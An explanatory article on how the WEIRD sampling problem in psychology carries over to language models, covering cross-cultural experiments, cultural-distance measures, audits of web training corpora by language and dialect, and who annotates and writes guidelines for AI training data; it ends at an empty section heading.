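# WEIRD samples and the under-representation of non-Western cultures in language datasets, annotation and benchmarks

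## WEIRD samples in psychology and how the same problem reaches language models

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Psychologists use the acronym for the populations that supply most of their experimental participants, especially American university students, and to warn that findings about these people may not hold elsewhere. Artificial intelligence researchers have since applied the term to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text from large collections of human writing, and some societies contribute far more of that writing than others. The people who label data for the models, and those who write the tests developers use to compare them, also come disproportionately from a few places.

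The argument in psychology is older, and its participants have already worked through what a skewed sample does and does not imply.

### Whom psychologists studied

In 2008 the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett published a count of participants in studies from leading journals in six subfields of psychology between 2003 and 2007. He found that 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, a group that includes Australia and Israel and holds about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) built on these figures in *The weirdest people in the world?*, the review that introduced the acronym WEIRD. They calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to be a study participant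 as a random person from outside the West.

Such figures alone do not make the findings wrong. A psychologist who tests only Americans can still learn about people everywhere if people hardly differ on the trait in question. Henrich and colleagues also accepted that, where people do differ, a sample near the middle of the human range at least approximates the typical person. Their review therefore had to argue both that psychologists sample a small part of humanity and that, on many traits, this part lies towards one end of the range. A count like Arnett's can establish the first claim, but the second needs experiments that give the same task to people in many societies. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), a blog post published the month after the review, called the second claim the more controversial.

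### Are WEIRD people unusual?

Some of the review's best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a researcher gives two strangers a sum of real money to divide. One player, the proposer, offers a share to the other, the responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. But among students in the United States, Europe and Asia, proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, and responders often reject offers below about 30%. Some researchers took this for an evolved, universal sense of fairness. In 2000 Martin Nowak and two colleagues built an evolutionary model of the game that matched the students' behaviour only when players knew one another's reputations.

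Two linked projects then tested the game and related games in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and subsistence farmers. In some of the smallest, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them. In the second project, which compared 15 societies, American adults who were not students made the second-highest average offers, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, the Americans gave the most, nearly double what the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia gave. People in almost half the societies also rejected offers that were too generous, which undergraduates do not do. Henrich and colleagues asked readers to imagine that Nowak's team had been Tsimane and had only Tsimane data. The plain model without reputations would have fitted those data, and the team would have had no reason to look for another.

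This is good evidence that Americans are unusual, but weaker evidence that being Western is the cause. Asian students bargain much as American students do. Across the societies, people tended to make higher offers if they lived more by buying and selling in markets, and if they belonged to a world religion.

In a study of spatial reasoning, researchers showed speakers of Dutch and of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, an arrow on a table that pointed to their right, which was also north. The participants then turned round to a second table, where one arrow pointed left (north) and another right (south), and were asked to choose the one that matched the first. Dutch speakers chose the arrow that pointed right, while Tzeltal speakers chose the one that pointed north. In a comparison of 20 languages, only English, Dutch and Japanese had speaker-centred left and right terms as their single preferred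 system. Psychologists still disagree about how much the arrow task reveals about thought, and because Japanese is not a Western language, these three languages do not form a Western group.

The Müller-Lyer illusion, the review's most famous example, has held up worst. Two lines have the same length, but the one whose end fins splay outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back like arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues measured how much longer they had to make the second line before people judged the two equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer, the largest difference among the 16 groups, while for San foragers of the Kalahari the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The favoured explanation was that people who grow up among square rooms learn to read such angles as the near and far corners of walls.

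Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this account is almost certainly false. Other animals are also subject to the illusion. It persists when the figure contains no straight lines, it occurs in touch as well as sight, and people blind from birth experience it after surgery restores their vision. The old field data also conflict. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found the strongest effect among the Urális and Sholagas, forest peoples of India, who showed a stronger effect than the English. Amir and Firestone still expect culture to shape some parts of visual processing, and their argument does not affect the bargaining results. But it removes the example that writers most often use to show how deep the differences go, and it is a reason to assess the second claim separately for each trait.

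Henrich and colleagues themselves limited their claim. They expected people everywhere to share a great deal, and they took no position on whether the differences they reviewed came from culture, environment or genes. They also left out personal values and personality, because nobody had assumed those were universal.

### Have the samples widened?

*The neglected 95% revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2021) repeated the original count in the same six journals for 2014 to 2018. The American share of authors and samples had fallen from around 70% to a little over 60%. Other English-speaking countries and Western Europe took up most of the difference. Africa, Asia, Latin America and the rest of the "majority world" supplied 4% to 5%.

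Newer figures from single journals are similar. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, found that 9% of the samples in *Psychological Science* in the first three months of 2023 came from non-Western countries, compared with 10% in both 2014 and 2017. The 2023 figure covers only 69 samples, which is too few to distinguish a small decline from no change but enough to rule out a large rise.

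British journals appear more varied. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, coded 1,293 samples from five British Psychological Society journals between 2021 and 2023. Western countries accounted for 67.6% of the samples, Asia for 9.9%, and Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together for 8.7%. Another 13.1% came from studies that did not report where participants lived. Researchers tend to leave out what they regard as normal, so Petrutiu and colleagues suspect that many of these samples were Western too, which would bring the Western share to about 80%. Only 18.9% of the samples consisted entirely of students, but 36.6% came from crowdsourcing sites, where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants there tend to be younger, more educated and less religious than their compatriots.

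Authorship has changed faster. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, a broad survey of the field's articles, found that 12% had at least one author from a non-WEIRD country in 2010 and 43.7% did in 2020. These authors may still recruit participants from WEIRD countries. They also publish less often in prestigious journals, according to *WEIRD psychological science*, an analysis of more than 900,000 authors. Psychology as a whole may therefore be growing more diverse while the journals that set its textbook findings have barely changed.

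### From a dichotomy to a distance

All these counts divide countries into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, and that division is the main objection to the label. Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, argues that "non-WEIRD" does not capture the complexity of the lives it covers. The term groups a software engineer in Bangalore with a Hadza forager only because neither counts as WEIRD. The Association for Psychological Science adds that comparisons between the two categories hide the variation within each country. That variation can undermine attempts to recruit more widely because, as Awad points out, highly educated people in non-Western countries tend to resemble Western participants. A study that reaches only them will understate the differences between societies.

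One response is to keep the acronym but treat most of its letters as matters of degree. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, follow earlier studies in scoring each country by its average years of schooling, an index of industrial performance, income per head and a rating of political rights. They classify countries as Western or non-Western using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's map of civilizations. Under this scheme, Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong score high overall without counting as Western. The scheme is easy to reproduce, but its theoretical basis is weak. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a critique of a large replication project that scored countries in a similar way, argues that the acronym was a rhetorical device, not a theory of what makes populations differ.

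Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, start instead from what people say they believe. Their measure, cultural distance, adapts a statistic from population genetics called the fixation index, or F<sub>ST</sub>. Geneticists use it to express how much of the genetic variation in two populations lies between them and how much within each. Muthukrishna and colleagues treat each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant of that gene. For one question,

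cultural distance = (H<sub>T</sub> − H<sub>g</sub>) / H<sub>T</sub>

where H<sub>T</sub> is the variation among everyone in the two populations taken together, and H<sub>g</sub> is the average variation within each.

Suppose 80% of country A and 40% of country B answer yes to a question. If the two countries count equally, 60% answer yes overall. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share of yes multiplied by the share of no, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 within A and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 within B, an average of 0.20. The distance between the countries is the share of the total variance that lies between them, which is (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.24, or one sixth. The other five sixths is disagreement within each country.

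The distance would be 0 if the two countries had the same share of yes answers, and 1 if everyone in A said yes and everyone in B said no. It also depends on how much people within each country agree. With 100% yes in A and 60% in B, the gap is again 40 points, but the distance rises to one quarter because there is now more agreement within countries. Older measures do not account for this. On the psychologist Geert Hofstede's well-known scale of individualism, Brazil and Turkey look alike, with scores of 38 and 37, although beliefs vary far more among Brazilians than among Turks.

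Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the full measure by averaging the distances over many questions from the World Values Survey, which asks national samples about family, religion, politics and trust. They used about 170,000 respondents from 80 countries, interviewed between 2005 and 2014. People in some societies tend to give stronger answers than people in others, so the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree" to make the distances reflect opposed views more than styles of answering. The table gives some of the results.

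| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Colombia | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Singapore is culturally closer to the United States than Britain is, and Sweden is as far from the United States as Japan is. Distance from the United States is not a general measure of WEIRDness, because it doesn't show the direction in which a country differs. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from the United States, and at similar distances from China, yet they are 0.261 apart, which is further than the United States is from Egypt.

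The measure depends on which questions the survey contains, and its scale is not linear, so a distance of 0.2 does not mean twice as different as 0.1. National averages also hide differences within countries. The average distance between regions of India is 0.11, about the distance between the United States and Japan. Still, the measure avoids the problem of sorting populations into two groups, because a researcher can name a comparison population and calculate how far another one is from it.

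### Where people enter a language model

Psychologists sample people to learn about them, whereas developers collect what people have written or judged to build something. A narrow sample can lead psychologists to false conclusions about humanity, while in a language model it can produce a system that works well for some users and badly for others, or that applies one society's assumptions to everyone. As in psychology, the narrowness of the sample and its effect have to be shown separately. Counting whose words went into a model can show that its sources are narrow, but only tests of the model can show that its behaviour is skewed as a result.

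Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage involves a different group of people. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Nobody recruited the people who wrote this text. They had internet access, a language with a presence online and some reason to publish, and their pages passed the developers' filters. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, put the share of the world's population with little or no internet access at 37%.

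After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training uses much less data to shape how it responds. People write example answers to sample requests, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they wrote or preferred. The people in this sample are hired workers who apply guidelines written by someone at the company. A few thousand people may therefore influence the manner and judgement of a system that gained its knowledge from the writing of millions.

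Annotation means labelling, rating or comparing items for a dataset, for instance by marking which comments are offensive. The labels are used in post-training, to train filters that keep some web pages out of pretraining, and as the correct answers for tests. When annotators disagree, dataset builders have often kept the majority's label, so the make-up of the group can decide the label. Mihalcea and colleagues note that AI models now do some of the labelling. People still influence those labels indirectly, since the labelling models learned from earlier data with a Western slant.

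Benchmarks, which come last, are fixed sets of test items that developers use to score and compare models. People write the questions and decide which answers count as right. A narrow benchmark affects a model indirectly, by leaving developers unaware of failures that no question tests and giving them little reason to fix them.

### Western samples in computing research

The researchers who study these systems have a sampling problem too. Zhou and colleagues compile counts from three computing conferences. At CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, 73% of the papers from 2016 to 2020 focused on Western populations. The figure was higher, 84% for 2018 to 2022, at FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of algorithms, even though that field exists partly to detect unequal treatment. At ICWSM, which covers research on the web and social media, 37% of papers relied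 solely on Western data, possibly because social media researchers can collect posts from abroad without recruiting anyone. These figures describe the people from whom computing researchers learn what users need and what counts as harm, and don't cover training text or annotators.

Mihalcea and colleagues argue that the same problem affects the whole process of building language models. They separate "knowledge bias", which a model acquires from its pretraining text, from "alignment bias", which post-training adds by favouring some ways of using that knowledge. More text from a neglected society may help with the first, while the second calls for preferences from other people. They also find Western bias in benchmarks, since reading comprehension tests may assume Western literary references and a standard test for bias in word associations rests on Western norms. They attribute these biases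 to a narrow group of developers and to commercial incentives that favour existing customers. On this view, if a company corrected only its training text, its annotators and benchmarks would still bias the model.

The argument in their position paper is stronger for some stages than for others. Its sections open with invented scenes, including one in which a Romanian boy asks an AI system for a role model and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu. The evidence comes from other people's studies, most of which examine a single stage. Few follow a skew from one stage to the next, which would be needed to support the claim about the whole process.

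Mihalcea and colleagues also hesitate over the word "WEIRD" in their title, because AI's coverage does not match the acronym's five letters exactly. For example, they cite a 2018 study which found that 75% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, long the most popular marketplace for annotation work, were in the United States and 16% were in India. The Indian workers are not Western, and India is not a rich country, but they have a computer, an internet connection and enough English to follow the instructions, which already sets them apart from most Indians.

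## Counts of whose text is in the training data

Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so researchers who audit pretraining text count things they can observe, such as a page's language, its server's country, its domain ending, or whether its author wrote "colour" or "color".

### The first audits

Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted almost 2,500 languages by how much data existed for each. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia articles to estimate the amount of unlabelled text. Seven languages, including English, Spanish, German, Japanese and French, had plenty of both, while 2,191 languages with a combined total of about a billion speakers had almost no data. The number of speakers explained only part of this gap. Dutch, with 29 million native speakers, had two million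 Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali, with 18 million, had 5,500 articles and two datasets.

However, article counts can be misleading. Joshi and colleagues placed Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, in a group with a "strong web presence", but a computer program had generated most of the articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied where the text in C4 came from. C4 is a widely used training corpus of 365 million English pages, filtered from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Dodge and colleagues located the servers hosting 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found 51.3% in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1% as many, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each of these four countries has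 tens of millions of English speakers.

A server's location is a poor guide to where the author is. Many websites rent space in foreign data centres, so the count probably understates Nigerian writing, though foreign hosting would have to be very common to explain a ratio of more than 3,000 to one. A host country's count also includes text written abroad. Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require applications in a language other than English, and Google translates foreign patents by machine.

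### Languages on the web today

Most open corpora still start from Common Crawl. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skills, lists each of 30 languages' share of pages in the March 2026 crawl and its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column of the table below shows pages per speaker, assuming a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, the size Common Crawl gives for October 2026.

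| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 590 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 960 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 990 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 98 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 180 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 2,500 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 120 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 38 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 12 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 2,200 |
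| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 5 |

English dominates the total page count but not the count per speaker (last column), because most of its speakers learned it as a second language and many of them write mainly in another. The languages with the most pages per speaker are those of rich countries, including Japan, so the pattern follows wealth at least as closely as it follows being Western. Arabic has about a fifteenth as many pages per speaker as English, and Tamil about a fiftieth.

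A language's share also depends on whether websites or pages are counted, because sites vary widely in size. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives both figures for Persian in July. It appeared on 0.9% of websites and 0.70% of pages, ahead of Arabic on both measures, although far more people speak Arabic. Persian therefore does not lack text. According to the paper, it is short of labelled data, which Joshi and colleagues also counted.

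The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* estimates that 19% of people speak English and that English accounts for 45% of web addresses. Its August 2026 follow-up, *How well does AI speak your language?*, plots speakers against web addresses for many languages. The languages of low- and middle-income countries have few web addresses for their number of speakers, even when they have hundreds of millions of them. Video is less lopsided. The 2025 report puts English at 21% of YouTube videos and Hindi at 7.6%, which equals Hindi speakers' share of the world's population. Hindi is not among the top seven languages by web addresses. Hindi speakers evidently publish a great deal, but a model trained on written web pages will not learn from most of it.

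A corpus can list many languages and still hold little text in most of them. FineWeb and FineWeb2, from the AI company Hugging Face, are large open corpora built from nearly a hundred Common Crawl releases. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) report in *FineWeb2* that about 40% of the documents passed FineWeb's test for English, and they built the second corpus from the other 60%. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have 10,000 documents or more. In 70% of the combinations, over half the documents come from websites devoted to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn a language's vocabulary and grammar from a translated gospel, but very little about how its speakers live.

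### How text drops out

Some people never write anything a crawler could find. Some are offline, and according to the World Bank's 2025 report, others do less online because their connections are slow or expensive or because they have few digital skills. Other people are online but write in a second language. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but accounts for one page in 10,000, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to the dominance of English on the Philippine web.

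The crawler then collects a sample of the pages that exist. Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages under each web address ending, and some country endings, such as .de for Germany, indicate a continent. European endings made up 22.8% of pages in 2012, 6.0% in 2013 and 25.8% in 2018. Europe's web cannot have shrunk by three quarters in one year, so the crawler must have covered different parts of the web. Since 2014 the archive has become more international, with Asian endings rising from 0.8% to 8.9% of pages by 2026 and African ones from 0.2% to 0.6%. But 45% of pages in 2026 had .com or .net addresses, which don't indicate a location. American sites mostly use such endings, so North America appears to supply only 1.6% of pages.

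The crawler also leaves out pages that site owners ask it not to copy, and it tries not to overload servers. As Common Crawl notes, it therefore tends to under-represent the most prominent sites. In October 2024 the foundation began asking volunteers for the addresses of non-English pages where the crawler could start. Its engineer Thom Vaughan reported that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses. Each can lead to many more pages, but nobody has shown how much they have changed the totals.

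Another archive would produce a different mixture of languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that combines Common Crawl with the Internet Archive, a digital library that also saves web pages. Common Crawl made up less than a fifth of the raw data but yielded about 60% of the final text. The Internet Archive supplied more text than Common Crawl for Chinese, Persian and a few smaller languages.

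Next, software has to recognise each page's language. Common Crawl uses CLD2, which covers 160 of the world's 7,000 or so languages, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested CLD2 and seven other identifiers on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled mostly by volunteers who speak them. They scored each identifier from 0 to 100 using F1, which is high only if the program finds most lines in a language and seldom gives that label to other lines. CLD2 averaged 79 on the 68 test languages it covers, and 50 when the languages it doesn't cover counted as zero.

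GlotLID, the identifier behind FineWeb2, covers far more languages. It scored 93 on Bible verses but 69 on web text in the languages it covers, because its training data for many small languages contained little except the Bible. *CommonLID* (2026), Common Crawl's blog post about the test, gives the example of an identifier that labelled an English reference as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. The reference was to an article by Adaobi Onyeakagbu on how Nigeria's states got their names.

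Even rare language-identification errors can fill a small corpus with text in another language. Suppose a crawl contains a million English pages and 100 in a small language, and the identifier gives the small language's label to one English page in 1,000. Even if it finds all 100 genuine pages, the resulting corpus will also contain 1,000 English pages, making it about 91% English. Penedo and colleagues looked for this problem by checking whether documents contained words typical of the language they were labelled as. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of these words. For some small languages, over 90% of the text was in a larger related language.

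Developers can reduce such errors by keeping only pages whose language the program identifies with high confidence, but then they also lose correctly labelled pages. Penedo and colleagues trained models on text filtered at different confidence cut-offs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best cut-off was above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but about 0.3 for Swahili, and even that low cut-off removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili. An earlier multilingual corpus, mC4, required 0.7 for every language.

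Quality filters remove much of what remains. They discard pages with signs of junk, such as repeated phrases or words of unusual length, but what is unusual depends on the language. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more, so limits set for English would reject good text in both. Burchell and colleagues saw a similar effect when they extracted sentences paired with English translations. They obtained more than 29 million pairs for Finnish and about 273,000 for Sinhala, and fewer than they expected for Japanese and Korean. They suspect this is because their tools handled European languages better, although the original web pages also differed in number and quality. When Penedo and colleagues set filter limits separately for each language, the models they trained improved in all nine languages they tested.

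The best-documented loss comes from C4's obscenity filter, which removed every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. It removed about 8% of the pages that had survived the other filters but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that it removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, against about 6% in English associated with white Americans. It also disproportionately removed text about gay and transgender people. Comparable figures for countries or cultures are scarce. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides lists of the websites in the archive and in three filtered corpora, from which others could calculate such figures.

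### American and British spelling

Counts by language treat English as one block. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, divided it by comparing 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. For each pair they calculated

American share = American count / (American count + British count)

If "color" occurs 75 times in a corpus and "colour" 25 times, the American share for that pair is 75%. The pairs were then combined within each of six pretraining corpora, with spelling differences kept separate from vocabulary differences.

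| Corpus | American share, spelling (%) | American share, vocabulary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Book Corpus | 86.8 | 75.0 |
| Wikipedia | 72.9 | 61.4 |
| C4 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3 | 67.8 |

Vocabulary is harder to count than spelling because British words such as "flat" and "lift" have other meanings that Americans use too. As a check, Nayeem and Rafiei built a second measure that scores phrases of two to five words by how much more common they are in American or British books. It correctly sorted 93% of 1,500 news passages from an American and a British outlet. It gave American shares of 72% to 80% on the six corpora. American forms were also more common than British ones in all 21 post-training datasets they examined, with 76% of occurrences overall.

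The corpora almost certainly skew towards American English, but the size of the skew depends on the share one expects. Nayeem and Rafiei test whether American and British English appear equally often. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so if only these two countries wrote in English, and wrote equally per head, the American share would be about 83%, higher than in five of the six corpora. The case that American English is over-represented therefore depends on other countries. Schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and many others follow British conventions, and if these countries were represented in proportion to their English speakers, the American share should be well below what the audit found. The counts can't show which of these countries are under-represented, because they don't distinguish an Indian author who writes "colour" from an English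 one.

### Who assembles the datasets

Other auditors have counted the organizations that make datasets. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) manually traced nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024 to 659 organizations in 67 countries. The text datasets are used mainly for post-training. Organizations in North America and Europe made about 93% of the text, and those in Africa and South America made less than 0.2%. The number of countries and languages grew over the years, but established contributors also kept expanding. Longpre and colleagues found no significant improvement since 2013 in how evenly the data were spread, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality.

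These numbers describe who decides what to collect and how to label it. A dataset's makers may differ from the people whose words it contains. For example, an American university can collect Swahili from Kenyans, and a Kenyan company can label American product reviews.

Training data can also come from text that was not written for the web. Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues at the French company Pleias described in 2025, holds about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. It includes digitized newspapers and books, government documents and scientific papers, and it contains some languages that pretraining corpora rarely include. However, its largest languages after English are French and German, so it adds much more non-English text than non-Western text. The out-of-copyright text is also old, because copyright lasts for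 decades, and out-of-copyright books about Africa were often written by European officials and missionaries.

### From pages to people

Those books are an example of a wider problem, which is that text about a society is not always text by its members. C4 contains a great deal of writing about Arabs, much of it by others. Dodge and colleagues found that 65.7% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Arab" were positive, compared with 73.2% in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was none in those from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. A count of pages that mention Arabs would not separate these sources.

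Language doesn't identify a place either. The Spanish share of a crawl combines text from Spain, Mexico, Peru and Spanish speakers in the United States, so a developer could double it without adding any pages from Peru. Much of what educated Indians and Nigerians publish is in English and is counted in the 41% English share. Some dataset builders have therefore begun to label web pages by region, as in FineWeb-CLaR.

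The assumption that a person wrote each page is also becoming less safe. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how many Common Crawl pages contain text that AI either wrote entirely or edited. Its figures imply that roughly a third of English-only pages did in August 2026, up from about 3% in February 2023. Growth has accelerated far more in English than in other languages, but the detector is less reliable outside English, so this comparison is uncertain. If it is right, part of the English text no longer represents English-speaking authors, and the crawl overstates how much more writing it holds by them than by speakers of other languages.

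The leading companies do not publish the corpora behind their current models, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Nayeem and Rafiei collected the available figures for older models. English made up about 93% of the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3, and about 90% for Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. These figures are roughly double English's share of Common Crawl, so the developers must have favoured English when they selected and added text. It is not known whether they still favour it as much, and nobody can find out by auditing a public crawl.

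Public counts nevertheless predict how well these models translate. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. Average quality closely tracked the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The disadvantage for small languages has narrowed with successive models. The study measured language skill, and a model could translate perfectly into Tamil while assuming that every wedding takes place in a church. To connect such assumptions to training text, researchers need the text as well as the model's answers, and they have mostly had to use open corpora, as in studies that trace models' preferences to Arabic pretraining data.

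## Who labels the data, and experiments with annotators from different countries

Few dataset makers publish where their annotators live, though this should be easy to find out because annotators are hired, unlike the people whose writing ends up in a web crawl. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 records for datasets in which people judge whether content is safe. Only eight gave both the annotators' demographics, such as age and gender, and some indication of their country.

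### The people who do the labelling

University researchers used to hire undergraduates to label data. That changed with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, whose makers used 49,000 annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical essay written largely by Google researchers, says that most annotators now live in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It concedes that reliable estimates are hard to find because companies often keep the figures private.

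The mix of annotators' countries depends on the marketplace. Most Mechanical Turk workers were American in 2018, but 48% of the people who labelled one collection of English tweets published that year came from Venezuela. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, mentions this case. All such datasets were in English in 2016, compared with 39% by 2023. The survey also estimated where the people who wrote the labelled tweets lived, using profile locations and location tags on posts. Most of the English tweets came from the United States and Britain, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were heavily under-represented relative to their numbers of English speakers. Jordan dominated the Arabic tweets, largely because the creators of the biggest Arabic dataset chose to sample there. These shares are rough, since the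 method could locate only 8% of all posts in the English datasets.

For about two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets, the documentation gives the origin of both the posts and the annotators, and the two at least partly match. None of the English datasets has both origins documented, so a developer who uses them can't tell whether the annotators knew the slang and politics of the people whose posts they judged.

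OpenAI twice published a demographic table of the labellers whose preferences shaped its models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% of the labellers who answered a survey were American and 30% were Filipino. The better-known table is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

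The group was so small that each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Still, most respondents were not from Western countries, so the InstructGPT team was not WEIRD in the way that a psychology department's participants are. But its members resembled those participants in age and education, so Awad's point about highly educated people outside the West also applies to them.

### Who writes the instructions

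InstructGPT did not acquire a largely Asian outlook, even though many of its labellers were Asian. OpenAI's researchers influenced the labels from the start. They flagged a set of sensitive texts and ranked some model answers themselves, gave the same tasks to applicants, and looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They then wrote the guidelines and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The guidelines told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but were later changed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders, depending on the instructions.

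Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model reflected their own preferences as well as the labellers'. They told labellers in the guidelines that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the guidelines also left room for opinion. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so in most cases nobody could see whether a second labeller would have disagreed.

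Smart and colleagues see this arrangement as part of a general pattern and ask whether that pattern produces an "inverse WEIRD" effect. Psychologists used Western participants to draw conclusions about everyone, whereas annotation companies have people outside the West classify text and photographs that come mostly from Western countries. The categories also come from Western countries. Technology companies often take their labels for race and gender from official forms such as the census, which reflect one country's way of dividing its population. The client or an in-house team often supplies the "gold" answers used to train annotators, so an annotator who sincerely reads an item differently appears to be making a mistake.

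Field research supports parts of this account. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two annotation companies, one in Sofia and one in Buenos Aires, where about 200 people worked, most of them young and from very poor neighbourhoods. They also interviewed managers at larger firms and engineers at a Berlin company that trains its systems on labelled images. According to Smart and colleagues' summary of the findings, race and gender categories were presented to the workers as self-evident facts. Workers seldom had a way to question a label, and they tried to guess which answer the client wanted. The firms assumed that whoever paid for the project could decide what the data meant.

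These are observations of a few workplaces, and *Discipline and Label* adds no data of its own. To measure how much of a label comes from the guideline and how much from the annotator, someone would have to give the same items to workers in several countries under different instructions. The nearest evidence in the essay is an American experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which changed the context given to annotators but kept the people the same. The annotators were less inclined to call tweets in African American English offensive when told the likely dialect. The information may have helped them understand the tweets, or they may not have wanted to look racist.

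Instructions also differ in how much they let annotators rely on their own opinions. A client can ask annotators whether a statement offends them, or ask only whether it insults someone and names a social group, and then decide for itself whether the statement is hate speech. Researchers who compare countries face the same choice, and a strict checklist would hide some of the differences they want to find.

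### Whose judgements the labels resemble

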